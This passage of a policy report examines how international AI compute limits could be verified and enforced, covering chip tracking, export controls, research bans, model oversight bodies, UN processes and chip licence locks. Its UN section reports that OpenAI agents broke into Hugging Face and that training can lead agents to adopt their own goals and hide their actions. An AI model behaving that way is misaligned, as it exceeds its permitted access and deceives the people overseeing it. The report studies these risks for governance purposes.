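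Under the worst-case estimate, an operator might still be able to get a one-terabyte model out of a 200,000-chip site in under three days. The device would also make it harder to remove the results of secret work from the building, but would not stop the work itself. Cankaya and colleagues say that the design still needs a physical trial and attacks by security specialists. The design justifies funding a prototype, but treaty negotiators cannot rely on it yet.

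### Finding chips that nobody has declared

These checks at declared sites are of little use if a state has enough chips elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI data to examine how many chips outsiders can already trace. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners.

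Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these chips, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. If those were all H100s working together at 40% of peak speed, they would need about a month to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest training limit in the proposals compared earlier. This is an upper bound on the size of a hidden project and does not show that one exists.

Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate sites, but those it found held only 15% of the world's frontier chips. It looked only for large, visible facilities, so a more thorough search by governments would find more.

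Large data centers are recognisable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. Data centers that draw less than about 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, are much harder to recognise.

| Size of site | Approximate power | Estimated number of data centers at least this large | What satellites can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 megawatts | 335 to 1,325 | Distinctive cooling equipment, if nobody has hidden the site |
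| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 megawatt | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | Equipment similar to that of many commercial buildings |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 megawatts | 10,000 to 30,000 | Little that sets the site apart |

The 10-megawatt figure comes from one small study, in which a researcher tested software that identifies data centers in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all those below it, but only four sites were below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is a single analysis. It shows that detection is possible at 10 megawatts but does not establish the smallest detectable site. Intelligence agencies may do better, but deliberate concealment would make detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

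These results are a serious problem for the strictest proposals. The MIRI draft requires monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents, a threshold about 1/600 of the size that satellites can reliably detect. Enforcing it would depend on sales records, informants and a good chip registry.

Governments can track new chips more easily than those already sold. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and one company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data center. If this worked, they would mainly have to search for chips bought before the agreement began. The number of untracked chips grows each year without a registry, so governments have reason to start one before they agree on any limits.

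### What chip-export checks could teach

The United States restricts the export of some AI chips, so it already needs to know where they go. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a guide for US policymakers, lists ten checks that the government, exporters or outside auditors could introduce within about a year. The checks cover where the chips are, who controls them and what they are for.

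One promising check estimates a chip's location from how quickly it answers a message. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A chip that replies to a trusted server within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal must travel there and back. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective and not invasive, although export authorities have not yet used it. It reveals little while chips are in transit or storage. Inspectors could also ask an owner, at short notice, to return a few randomly chosen chips.

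On-site inspections also rate highly, but they are expensive and intrusive, and inspectors can be fooled. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly deceived inspectors about the missing equipment. Avellar and Grunewald conclude from the case that inspectors should confirm that machines work, examine their labels for tampering and verify the identities of the people who show them around.

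Checks on what customers do with their chips are weaker. An exporter can compare a customer's stated purpose with its normal business, which may expose a clumsy lie but gives little evidence of what the chips compute. Export controls therefore test chip tracking better than they test ways of checking declared training runs.

Another obstacle is that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces these controls, has a small budget and outdated technology. The government has requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think that would still not be enough. Enforcement would take more staff under a treaty, which would also cover chips that never cross a border. The United States would also have to accept checks on its own data centers.

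### Checking restrictions on research

A ban on certain AI research is harder to verify than a limit on large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the technical innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The study found that about half of the innovations had required less than eight H100-equivalents of computing capacity to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

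Two facts make checking compliance somewhat easier. Many ideas need large-scale tests, which are easier to detect. Few people can advance frontier AI, probably tens of thousands at most, so inspectors could concentrate on them and their employers.

Scher lists 28 possible measures in four groups:

- **Secret projects:** whistleblower programs, intelligence work, interviews and international search warrants.
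- **Declared organisations:** resident auditors, records that inspectors can request, and AI systems that review code for prohibited work.
- **Declared chips:** checks on training code and data, and on whether people are using AI models to do banned research.
- **Preventing the spread of AI research tools:** security for algorithms and for models that could carry out research themselves.

Some of these measures have precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and the inspected state cannot refuse, but no state has used this power.

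AI could make verification harder or easier. People can copy an AI system that does research and run it in secret, and it will have no colleagues for inspectors to interview. But inspectors can monitor an AI system's work closely without invading a person's privacy. An AI reviewer could also read a company's code and report only suspected violations, if inspectors could trust the reviewer and be sure that it saw all the code.

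Making research illegal would deter many people even if inspectors could not find every violation. Scher estimates that total effort on frontier research might fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative. Treaty drafters could reasonably expect such a ban to slow progress, but they should not assume it would stop every small group, which is another reason to review compute limits regularly.

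### The costs of checking

Verification can expose the secrets it is supposed to protect. A frontier model's weights and algorithms are very valuable to competitors and foreign militaries, and a tap or sensor could contain hidden equipment for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues recommend that both sides examine the same simple designs, oversee manufacturing and take apart a random sample of devices. This would take time, and both governments would probably refuse it at military sites without strong assurances.

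Inspectors could also gain too much power over ordinary people. Limiting checks to very large data centers protects most computer users, but restrictions on research involve much closer surveillance of individuals. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' work computers, reviews before publication, sting operations and polygraph tests, although a 2003 review by the US National Research Council did not find polygraphs reliable for screening staff. Scher warns that some of the measures may prove undesirable on closer study. Chips that run only approved work could also be abused, because whoever approves the work could shut down a rival. Requiring several parties to agree before anyone can block a chip would reduce that risk.

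False alarms can damage an agreement too. Suppose inspectors monitor 200 sites, one of which is breaking the rules. A yearly check has a 90% chance of flagging that site and a 5% chance of flagging each of the others. It will flag about ten honest sites a year on average, so each alarm has only about an 8% chance of being correct. Inspectors need a way to ask questions and gather more evidence before anyone makes a public accusation. Kimpson compares an alarm from a power sensor to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but does not prove a violation.

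Even perfect verification shows only that a developer has followed the rule. Inspectors might prove that a model used less training compute than the limit or passed every required test, but the model could still be dangerous if the limit was too high or the tests missed an important ability. Baker and colleagues treat the choice of effective rules as a separate, unsolved problem. Governments should therefore judge a verification system by how well it checks compliance, and keep testing whether the rules reduce risk.

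## Setting up an oversight body

Inspectors need a body that employs them, decides where to send them and judges what they find. Governments could set up this body before they agree on any limits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957, more than a decade before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it most of its inspections. *Article III* of a draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence, would create a new agency for AI. No such institution exists yet, as a footnote to the article notes.

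### Four existing institutions

Most proposals for AI institutions borrow from a scientific panel, an inspectorate, an auditor of national regulators or a joint laboratory.

| | IPCC (climate science) | IAEA (nuclear inspections) | ICAO (aviation safety) | CERN (particle physics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | Assesses research and reports to governments | Inspects nuclear sites and can report violations to the UN Security Council | Sets standards and audits the national authorities that apply them | Builds and runs shared accelerators |
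| Access | Mainly published studies | Declared nuclear sites, and other places in states that accept wider inspections | Regulators' documents, staff and offices | Its own machines and data |
| Voting | Consensus of 195 governments | 35-member board, mostly by simple majority | 36-member council, with two thirds needed to adopt a standard | One vote per member state, with two thirds needed for the budget |
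| Staff and budget | Small secretariat, unpaid authors and about CHF 10 million a year | About 2,500 staff and a regular budget of roughly €400 million a year | Several hundred staff and a little over C$100 million a year | About 2,700 staff and roughly CHF 1.3 billion a year |

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has scientists assess existing studies instead of doing new research. Governments then approve the summary line by line, which makes it awkward for them to dispute the findings later. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, gave governments a shared account of the problem as they negotiated the climate convention of 1992. Its best-known mistake was a claim in the 2007 report that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim had no sound scientific source, and the IPCC retracted it in 2010.

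An AI panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) would struggle to keep up with the technology. The IPCC takes six to seven years to produce each round of reports, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, and developers may release many new models in that time. Evidence would also be harder to obtain, because much of it is inside the companies that build frontier models, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves.

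The IAEA is good at checking what a state has declared. In 1992, its inspectors analysed samples from North Korea and found that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. But before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and missed a secret weapons program, part of it at a complex they were visiting. Governments responded in 1997 with a protocol that gives inspectors wider access in the states that accept it.

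Nuclear inspectors look for a scarce material they can weigh, and they treat eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Nobody can name an equivalent quantity for AI, and people can copy a model's weights. The IAEA also mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty choose which of their civilian sites to open. An AI inspectorate would have to do most of its work in the United States and China, the two most powerful countries.

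The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has audited national aviation authorities, rather than airlines, since 1999. In 2015, it issued a public warning about Thailand's regulator. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, Thailand reformed the regulator, and ICAO lifted the warning in 2017. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, exposed a weakness in this approach. The US regulator had done well in ICAO's audits, but it had delegated much of the aircraft's safety assessment to Boeing.

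Auditors of AI regulators could easily miss the same problem, because the regulators would depend heavily on developers' expertise. Aviation authorities also have decades of crash investigations to learn from. Nearly every country has an aviation authority, but few have a regulator that can test a frontier model.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets about 25 member states share machines that none would build alone. In 2012, its scientists announced the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists had sought for decades. In 2008, a faulty electrical connection had damaged its new accelerator nine days after it first ran. Repairs took more than a year, and there was no second machine to use in the meantime.

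CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, but a joint AI laboratory would have to keep its best models secret, perhaps even from some of its own members. It would also cost far more than CERN. The $35 billion that Epoch AI estimates for one recent data center would fund CERN for about 20 years.

### Proposals for AI institutions

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, propose four bodies with separate jobs:

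- A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert agreement on opportunities and risks, much as the IPCC does for climate change.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced systems and give poorer countries access to them.
- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers computing power and access to frontier models, in a collaboration on the scale of CERN.

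Ho and colleagues also describe likely problems. The commission would have little settled science to assess, and the collaborative could spread dangerous technology. The safety project might draw researchers away from developers, who need them, and developers might refuse to share their models.

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) adapt the ICAO model in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. An international organisation would certify whole jurisdictions rather than companies. A country would be certified if its laws met an agreed standard and its regulator enforced them. Other members could restrict trade in AI products and chips with countries that were not certified. This would require fewer inspectors and reveal fewer company secrets to the organisation. But its certificates would be only as reliable as the national regulators, and the proposal leaves out military AI.

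Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) make a more drastic proposal. Their *Multinational AGI Consortium* would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. This would end the race among developers, which a laboratory like CERN could not do by itself. But if the consortium misjudged a model's safety, no government could turn to an equally advanced project for a second opinion.

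Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China in charge of their proposed halt. The two countries would form an Executive Council, which could add other states with power or leverage over AI development. The council would be small so that it could change the rules quickly. The related treaty draft would instead create an International Superintelligence Agency that resembles existing UN bodies.

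| | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Treaty draft, Article III |
|---|---|---|
| Council | The United States and China at first | 15 states: the Security Council's five permanent members and ten that serve two-year terms |
| Voting | Neither founding member can outvote the other | One vote each and no vetoes |
| Emergency limits | Expire after 30 days unless both founders approve | Expire after 30 days unless a majority approves |
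| Role of all other members | They join a coalition that the council governs | Each has one vote in a yearly conference that sets policy, adopts the budget and elects the ten |

Ten states are enough for a quorum under Article III, and a majority of those present and voting can approve a change. Six countries could therefore tighten a limit on American and Chinese developers even if both governments objected. The ten elected members could also appoint or dismiss the agency's director-general over the objections of all five permanent members, since ten votes out of 15 meet the two-thirds requirement. Smaller countries might welcome these rules, but it is hard to see why the United States or China would accept them.

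### What the United Nations has built so far

The UN has a scientific panel and a yearly discussion on AI, but no inspection body. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created both in August of that year. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They assess existing research in a yearly report that informs policy without prescribing it, and can issue shorter briefs on particular topics. Their mandate excludes military AI.

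Governments adopted the resolution without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States demanded one on the 40 appointments to the panel, which it called a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to the UN, the appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. The General Assembly can therefore start an institution without American support, but it cannot order American companies to open their records.

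The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on July 1, 2026, four months after its first meeting. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel also says that policymakers need evidence before they act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear.

On September 21, the panel followed with a brief on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face in July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports that three conditions for losing control had occurred together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel blamed neglect of basic cybersecurity, but was more worried that current training methods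 can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control.

The panel can publish this quickly partly because governments do not approve its findings. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the briefs also receive less scientific scrutiny than the yearly reports. The IPCC's glacier error got through a much slower review, so the panel would benefit from a public procedure for correcting mistakes.

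In July, *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, by the writer Salvaggio (2026), criticised the first report for defining AI in a way that leaves out the people who develop and train it. Policies based on such a definition could overlook developers' responsibility. The September brief partly answers this criticism by examining an incident involving a named company and the precautions that people failed to take.

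The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly discussion that lasts up to two days and makes no binding decisions. It first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7. Secretary-General António Guterres announced several initiatives there, including a Global Fund for AI and a child safety pledge, according to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026). The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, is more ambitious, as its co-chairs will consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance.

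### The Security Council meeting and Guterres's call

The Security Council can bind all UN members, so its views matter for any inspectorate. On September 23, 2026, it held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the briefings by Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Bengio rejected the companies' argument that they cannot slow down because they are in a race: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can."

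The speakers from industry supported a range of international standards, systems and agreements. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and a fast system for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and evaluation systems that states could use to assess frontier models. These proposals would give governments more information but would not necessarily give an international body the power to stop a company.

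The permanent members of the UN Security Council disagreed about international authority over AI. France urged countries to write rules together within the UN and build a global governance mechanism, while Russia said each state should decide on its own controls (尚 and 谭, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026). China's ambassador warned against "digital hegemony" and called AI a shared asset for humanity (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). The US delegate, Michael Kratsios, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). Any permanent member can veto a binding decision, so the US position alone prevents the Council from creating an inspectorate for now.

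At a summit in Bridgetown, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for an AI risk management framework within a year, including independent oversight. He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). The next day, he told the Security Council that the companies that build AI must be held accountable, and that the concentration of power in a few countries and companies was worrying (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

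The call leaves open who would oversee AI and what they could inspect, but it fits the UN's calendar, since the May 2027 Dialogue falls halfway through the year. Governments could agree there on a mandate for a small oversight body and leave its stronger powers for later. ICAO, for example, existed for about half a century before it began mandatory audits.

### Mandate and members

A founding text should first specify which jobs the body will do, because some of them conflict. The IAEA both promotes nuclear energy and inspects nuclear facilities, a combination critics have long complained about. The conflict would be sharper for an AI laboratory that also inspected its competitors, since it could learn their methods or delay their projects. Scientific assessment should also be independent of inspection, because governments would have more reason to pressure the scientists if a finding automatically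 triggered an inspection.

Drafters also have to decide whether the text covers military projects. Excluding them makes agreement easier, as it did for the UN panel, but a state could then move a forbidden training run to a military site. A body that only collects incident reports can still function with this gap, but an inspectorate enforcing a limit on frontier training would need at least some way to confirm how much computing power military sites contain.

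An oversight body with only the United States and China as members would cover most frontier developers and could start quickly, but other countries would bear risks that they had no part in judging. One solution is to admit more countries and let every member vote on the budget and general policy, while a small council makes urgent decisions. Some council seats should go to countries without frontier developers, because they have less to gain from lax rules.

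### Voting and deadlock

Each veto makes a decision harder. Suppose that every council member has an independent 80% chance of supporting a proposal:

| Voting rule | Chance that the proposal passes |
|---|---|
| Two members, both must agree | 0.8² = 64% |
| Five members, all must agree | 0.8⁵ = 33% |
| Fifteen members, simple majority | More than 99% |

Allies tend to vote together, so real votes are not independent. The figures also leave out what happens after a vote. A powerful state that loses an important vote may ignore the decision or leave the council, so a council that passes every proposal could still achieve little.

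The default outcome when members disagree may matter more than the number of vetoes. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, US and Chinese inspectors must both approve a medium-sized training run, so if they disagree, the run does not go ahead. But an emergency reduction in a compute limit expires unless both governments approve it, so disagreement restores the looser limit. Negotiators could instead keep the stricter limit until members agree to relax it. This would protect against a sudden technical advance, but it would let one government hold back everyone's industry by refusing to vote.

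An oversight body can use different voting rules for different decisions. A minority of members, perhaps a third, could be enough to start an inspection, since an unnecessary inspection does relatively little harm. A permanent change to the limits should require broader support, including from the states where most developers are based.

### Access, confidentiality and recruitment

The UN panel has no right to demand evidence, so it depends on what companies and other researchers share when it studies an incident. An oversight body that certifies models would need much more access. Its staff should be able to test a model, including a version without the usual safeguards, before release and during internal use. They should also be able to read incident records and interview employees. With a standard access agreement attached to the treaty, the body would not have to negotiate with each developer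 after something had gone wrong.

Developers and governments will resist this access unless the body can keep secrets. In 1999, news reports revealed that American intelligence had used a UN weapons inspection commission to spy on Iraq. The reports badly damaged the commission, and the UN replaced it the same year. An AI inspectorate could keep most evidence at the developer's site and use inspection devices that release only a pass or fail result. It should also record who sees each file and bar staff from passing information to their own governments. Outsiders will not trust a certificate if all the reasons for it are secret, but the body can still publish its conclusions and methods.

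Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and developers pay them very well. If the body hired 200 specialists at a total cost of $1 million each, it would spend $200 million, which is about half the IAEA's regular budget but less than 1% of the cost of that $35 billion data center. Governments could reduce the bill by lending staff from their own institutes, but those staff might remain loyal to the governments that sent them.

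States also need to have less say over who inspects them. In 2023, Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, which its agreement with the agency allowed. An AI treaty could let a country reject a few named people each year but not everyone with a particular skill or nationality.

### Funding and appeals

An oversight body's funders can threaten to stop paying. The United States ended its payments to UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, after it admitted Palestine in 2011, and UNESCO lost more than a fifth of its budget. The agency proposed in the treaty draft would face a similar risk, because its members would pay according to a scale based on the UN's, under which the United States pays about 22% of the regular budget and China about 20%. A reserve large enough to cover a year or two of spending would give the agency time to replace a missing contribution.

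The scientific panel's funding is less secure. The resolution provides for support only "within existing resources" and encourages voluntary contributions, including from companies. Donors must make their payments public, but a panel that needs a company's money may still hesitate to criticise that company. A compulsory fee on large data centers or AI chips would be safer, as long as the companies paying it had no influence over how the body spent the money.

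A developer that fails a test should be able to appeal, since evaluators make mistakes and a delay can cost it a great deal. Existing procedures are too slow. In 2017, Qatar complained to ICAO after four neighbours closed their airspace to its aircraft. The International Court of Justice took until July 2020 just to confirm that ICAO's council could hear the complaint, and the dispute ended in 2021 without a ruling. An AI body could appoint a standing group of independent experts who must decide within, say, 30 days. An order to stop a training run should remain in force during the appeal, because the developer could otherwise finish the run before the appeal is decided.

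### Capture by companies or states

Capture means that an institution comes to serve the interests it is supposed to oversee. Companies can capture an institution without bribery, by employing most of the experts and supplying most of the evidence. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology firms. Four members cannot control the panel, and they may know things that others don't. In an inspectorate, though, people with such jobs should not judge their employer or its rivals, and former staff should have to wait before joining a company they inspected.

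States can capture an institution too. Ukraine abstained in the vote on the UN panel because it believed Russia's nominee had close links to Russian state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. In 2002, the United States led a successful campaign to dismiss José Bustani, the head of the organisation that inspects chemical weapons sites. Members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions, well above the required two thirds of votes cast. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. The treaty draft also requires a two-thirds vote to recall its director-general, but a single long term and a list of permitted grounds for dismissal would offer better protection.

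### The objection about authoritarian power

An AI oversight body could threaten freedom even if nobody captures it. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would concentrate AI infrastructure in fewer places, monitor training runs and track researchers, and that governments could abuse all these powers. For example, a state could use inspections to intimidate a university, or classify a critic's work as forbidden research. The two countries in charge could also use the rules to keep all other countries permanently behind.

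Scher and colleagues reply that the current path is worse. If a private company builds a superintelligence it can control, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled economic and military power, with little public oversight. A halt would give societies time to prepare for this. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear sites and restricts some research. They would limit abuse by narrowing the new powers, sharing control among several countries and making the system more transparent.

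Comparing inspectors' powers with those a developer might gain on the current path is fair, and persuasive to people who expect superintelligence soon. But the danger of a few people controlling a superintelligence arises only if someone can align it, which Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to do. Someone who shares their pessimism would support the halt mainly to prevent extinction, and would have less reason to worry about who controls the system.

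The reply also compares a halt with an almost unregulated race, but national licensing, public representatives on company boards and limits on government use of AI could reduce the concentration of power without tracking researchers around the world. These measures may not prevent a catastrophe, but they weaken the claim that a halt is the safer choice for freedom.

The precedents are less reassuring than Scher and colleagues suggest, because they show that democracies can create such powers but not that democracies keep them within bounds. In 2015, a US appeals court found that the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records went beyond what Congress had authorised. Sharing control with China would add a second government that could object to abuses, but the Chinese government does little to protect dissidents.

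The objection is strongest against the restrictions on research and much weaker against inspections of very large data centers. A body limited to those sites would not cover small secret projects, but it would be far harder to use against ordinary people.

A halt also leaves someone with the power to end it. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a globally monitored project to develop advanced AI cautiously. Whoever ran that project might hold the concentrated power the halt was meant to prevent. Before its two most powerful members have an advantage to protect, the treaty should therefore specify who can approve a restart, who would control the resulting system and how other countries could stop it.

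## Enforcing the rules, including on countries that stay out

An oversight body can report that a country has broken the rules, but it can't force the country to comply. Other governments have to act on the report, and they may also have to deal with countries that never accepted the rules. A country can gain by cheating unless the expected penalty outweighs the benefit, so a regime needs penalties that governments are willing to use.

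### From a suspicion to a penalty

Governments usually begin with a private question and turn to harsher measures if the answer is unsatisfactory.

| Response | Who decides | Speed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Any member can ask | Days | The accused state stalls while the work continues |
| Inspection on demand | A council of members | About a day after approval | The accused state blocks the vote or moves files before inspectors arrive |
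| Public finding | The council or the oversight body | Days to weeks | The evidence is too secret to publish, or a powerful state ignores the finding |
| Loss of cloud access | Governments of the countries where providers are based | Hours | The user hides behind another company or has its own chips |
| Loss of chip supplies | Exporting governments | Months to years before it hurts | Smuggling, stockpiles and domestic production |
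| Sanctions | The UN Security Council or individual governments | Weeks to impose, often years to work | Vetoes, and trade through countries that don't take part |
| Sabotage or force | Individual states | Hours to months | Retaliation, a mistaken target or surviving copies of the model |

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the Executive Council can approve a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours, and officials may search people and vehicles that leave in the meantime. A country can face at most 20 of these inspections a year.

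Even these deadlines are long compared with a training run. In six days, 100,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times the draft's threshold for banning training. A 100-gigabit connection could transfer a one-terabyte model out of the building in 80 seconds. A treaty could require the operator to pause disputed work as soon as another member files a complaint backed by evidence. Some members might complain just to delay a rival, so the pause should end after a week or two unless inspectors find something.

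The draft's voting rule is a more serious weakness. The council approves inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own sites. By contrast, an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote within 12 hours to stop it. According to MIRI, the draft's council also makes its other decisions unanimously. Either country could therefore block a finding against itself and any resulting penalties, such as surrendering chips. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both governments all the technical body's information, so that each can reach its own conclusion.

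### Chip supplies as leverage

A few governments, mainly those of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, could cut off most countries' supply of advanced chips. But a cutoff works slowly, because a country could keep training forbidden models on the chips it already had. The world's computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, a country that kept its chips but received no more would have 38% of its former share of world capacity after one year and 15% after two.

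Cloud providers can stop a customer much faster because they control the machines. But this works only if they know who the customer really is and providers in other countries refuse the same customer.

Chips that run only with several governments' approval would let those governments cut off computing as quickly as a cloud provider can, even on hardware in another country. A lock in each chip would check for a digitally signed licence. Several governments would hold signing keys, and the chip would stop when its licence ran out unless enough of them signed a new one. If a licence needed both American and Chinese signatures, either government could shut down the other's chips. Requiring any two of three signatures would prevent one government from doing so alone.

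A licence's length matters as much as the number of signatures. A 30-day licence for 100,000 H100s would allow about 10²⁶ operations, 100 times the MIRI draft's limit. To enforce that limit, licences would have to last only hours or cover a fixed number of operations.

Today's chips have no such locks, and a state that holds a chip for years would have plenty of time to break its lock. A flaw in the lock could also let hackers shut down computers that hospitals or banks need. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown features in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had any and argued publicly against kill switches. China would probably accept a lock only if its engineers could examine the design and its government also held a key to American chips.

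Scher and colleagues mention two alternatives that their draft does not require. The United States and China could install shutdown switches in each other's data centers, or both could place important data centers in third countries that would seize them after a violation.

### What American export controls have achieved

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which makes its export controls the best available test of chip supplies as leverage. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On December 3, 2026, Huang told a Senate committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them, as Caro (2026) recounts in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*. The scale remained unclear after the hearing, according to McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s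 Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled chips and chips used remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Stopping smuggling would not affect remote use, because US export rules do not yet cover cloud access. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. US authorities have also investigated whether Megaspeed smuggled chips.

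Responsibility for a chip becomes harder to establish each time someone resells it. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and server makers are not liable for what a reseller does unless they know the reseller plans to divert the chips. The companies must ask questions when they see warning signs, and they may not deliberately avoid finding out. The US government can fine foreign resellers on its own authority, but it usually needs another country to extradite them before it can put them on trial.

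Official decisions have also weakened the controls. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that the US Commerce Department approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to a Chinese company whose Beijing office appeared vacant and whose owners had links to a fund on the department's blacklist. Mills also reports that Chinese manufacturers had 41% of their home market for AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen from about 95% in 2022 to 55%. A country that loses access to foreign chips has a strong reason to make its own, which makes the next cutoff less effective.

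The controls have probably limited China's share of the world's computing power, but they have not stopped it from building models a few months behind the best American ones. Leverage over chips would work better against smaller countries, which have no prospect of making advanced chips themselves. It would also work better if China had joined the agreement and was helping to stop smugglers.

### Three precedents

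The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals gave countries a commercial reason to join. From 1990, members could not import the main chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export to them. Non-members that could show they followed the protocol's limits on the chemicals were exempt. Every UN member eventually joined, and production of the chemicals fell by about 99%. The availability of substitutes and a fund that helped poorer countries pay for the change also contributed. Violations still occurred. In 2018, scientists reported unexpected emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after a crackdown there.

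An AI agreement could copy both the trade limits and the exemption. Members would sell advanced chips and cloud services only to countries that had joined or accepted the same inspections. This would pressure countries outside the agreement without punishing those that behaved safely but objected to membership.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments that sets standards against money laundering, has no treaty and cannot impose fines. It publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls and a "black list" of the most serious cases. Banks treat listed countries as riskier, so a listing costs a country money even if no government acts. In a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Pakistan spent four years on the grey list and got off it in 2022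 after completing a 34-point plan.

FATF has had much less effect on states that are already isolated, such as North Korea, which has been on the black list since 2011. Politics also affects who gets listed. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but repeatedly declined Ukraine's requests to blacklist it. A similar list of countries with weak AI regulators could influence chip sellers, cloud companies and insurers, but it would not deter a government that valued a secret AI project more than foreign investment.

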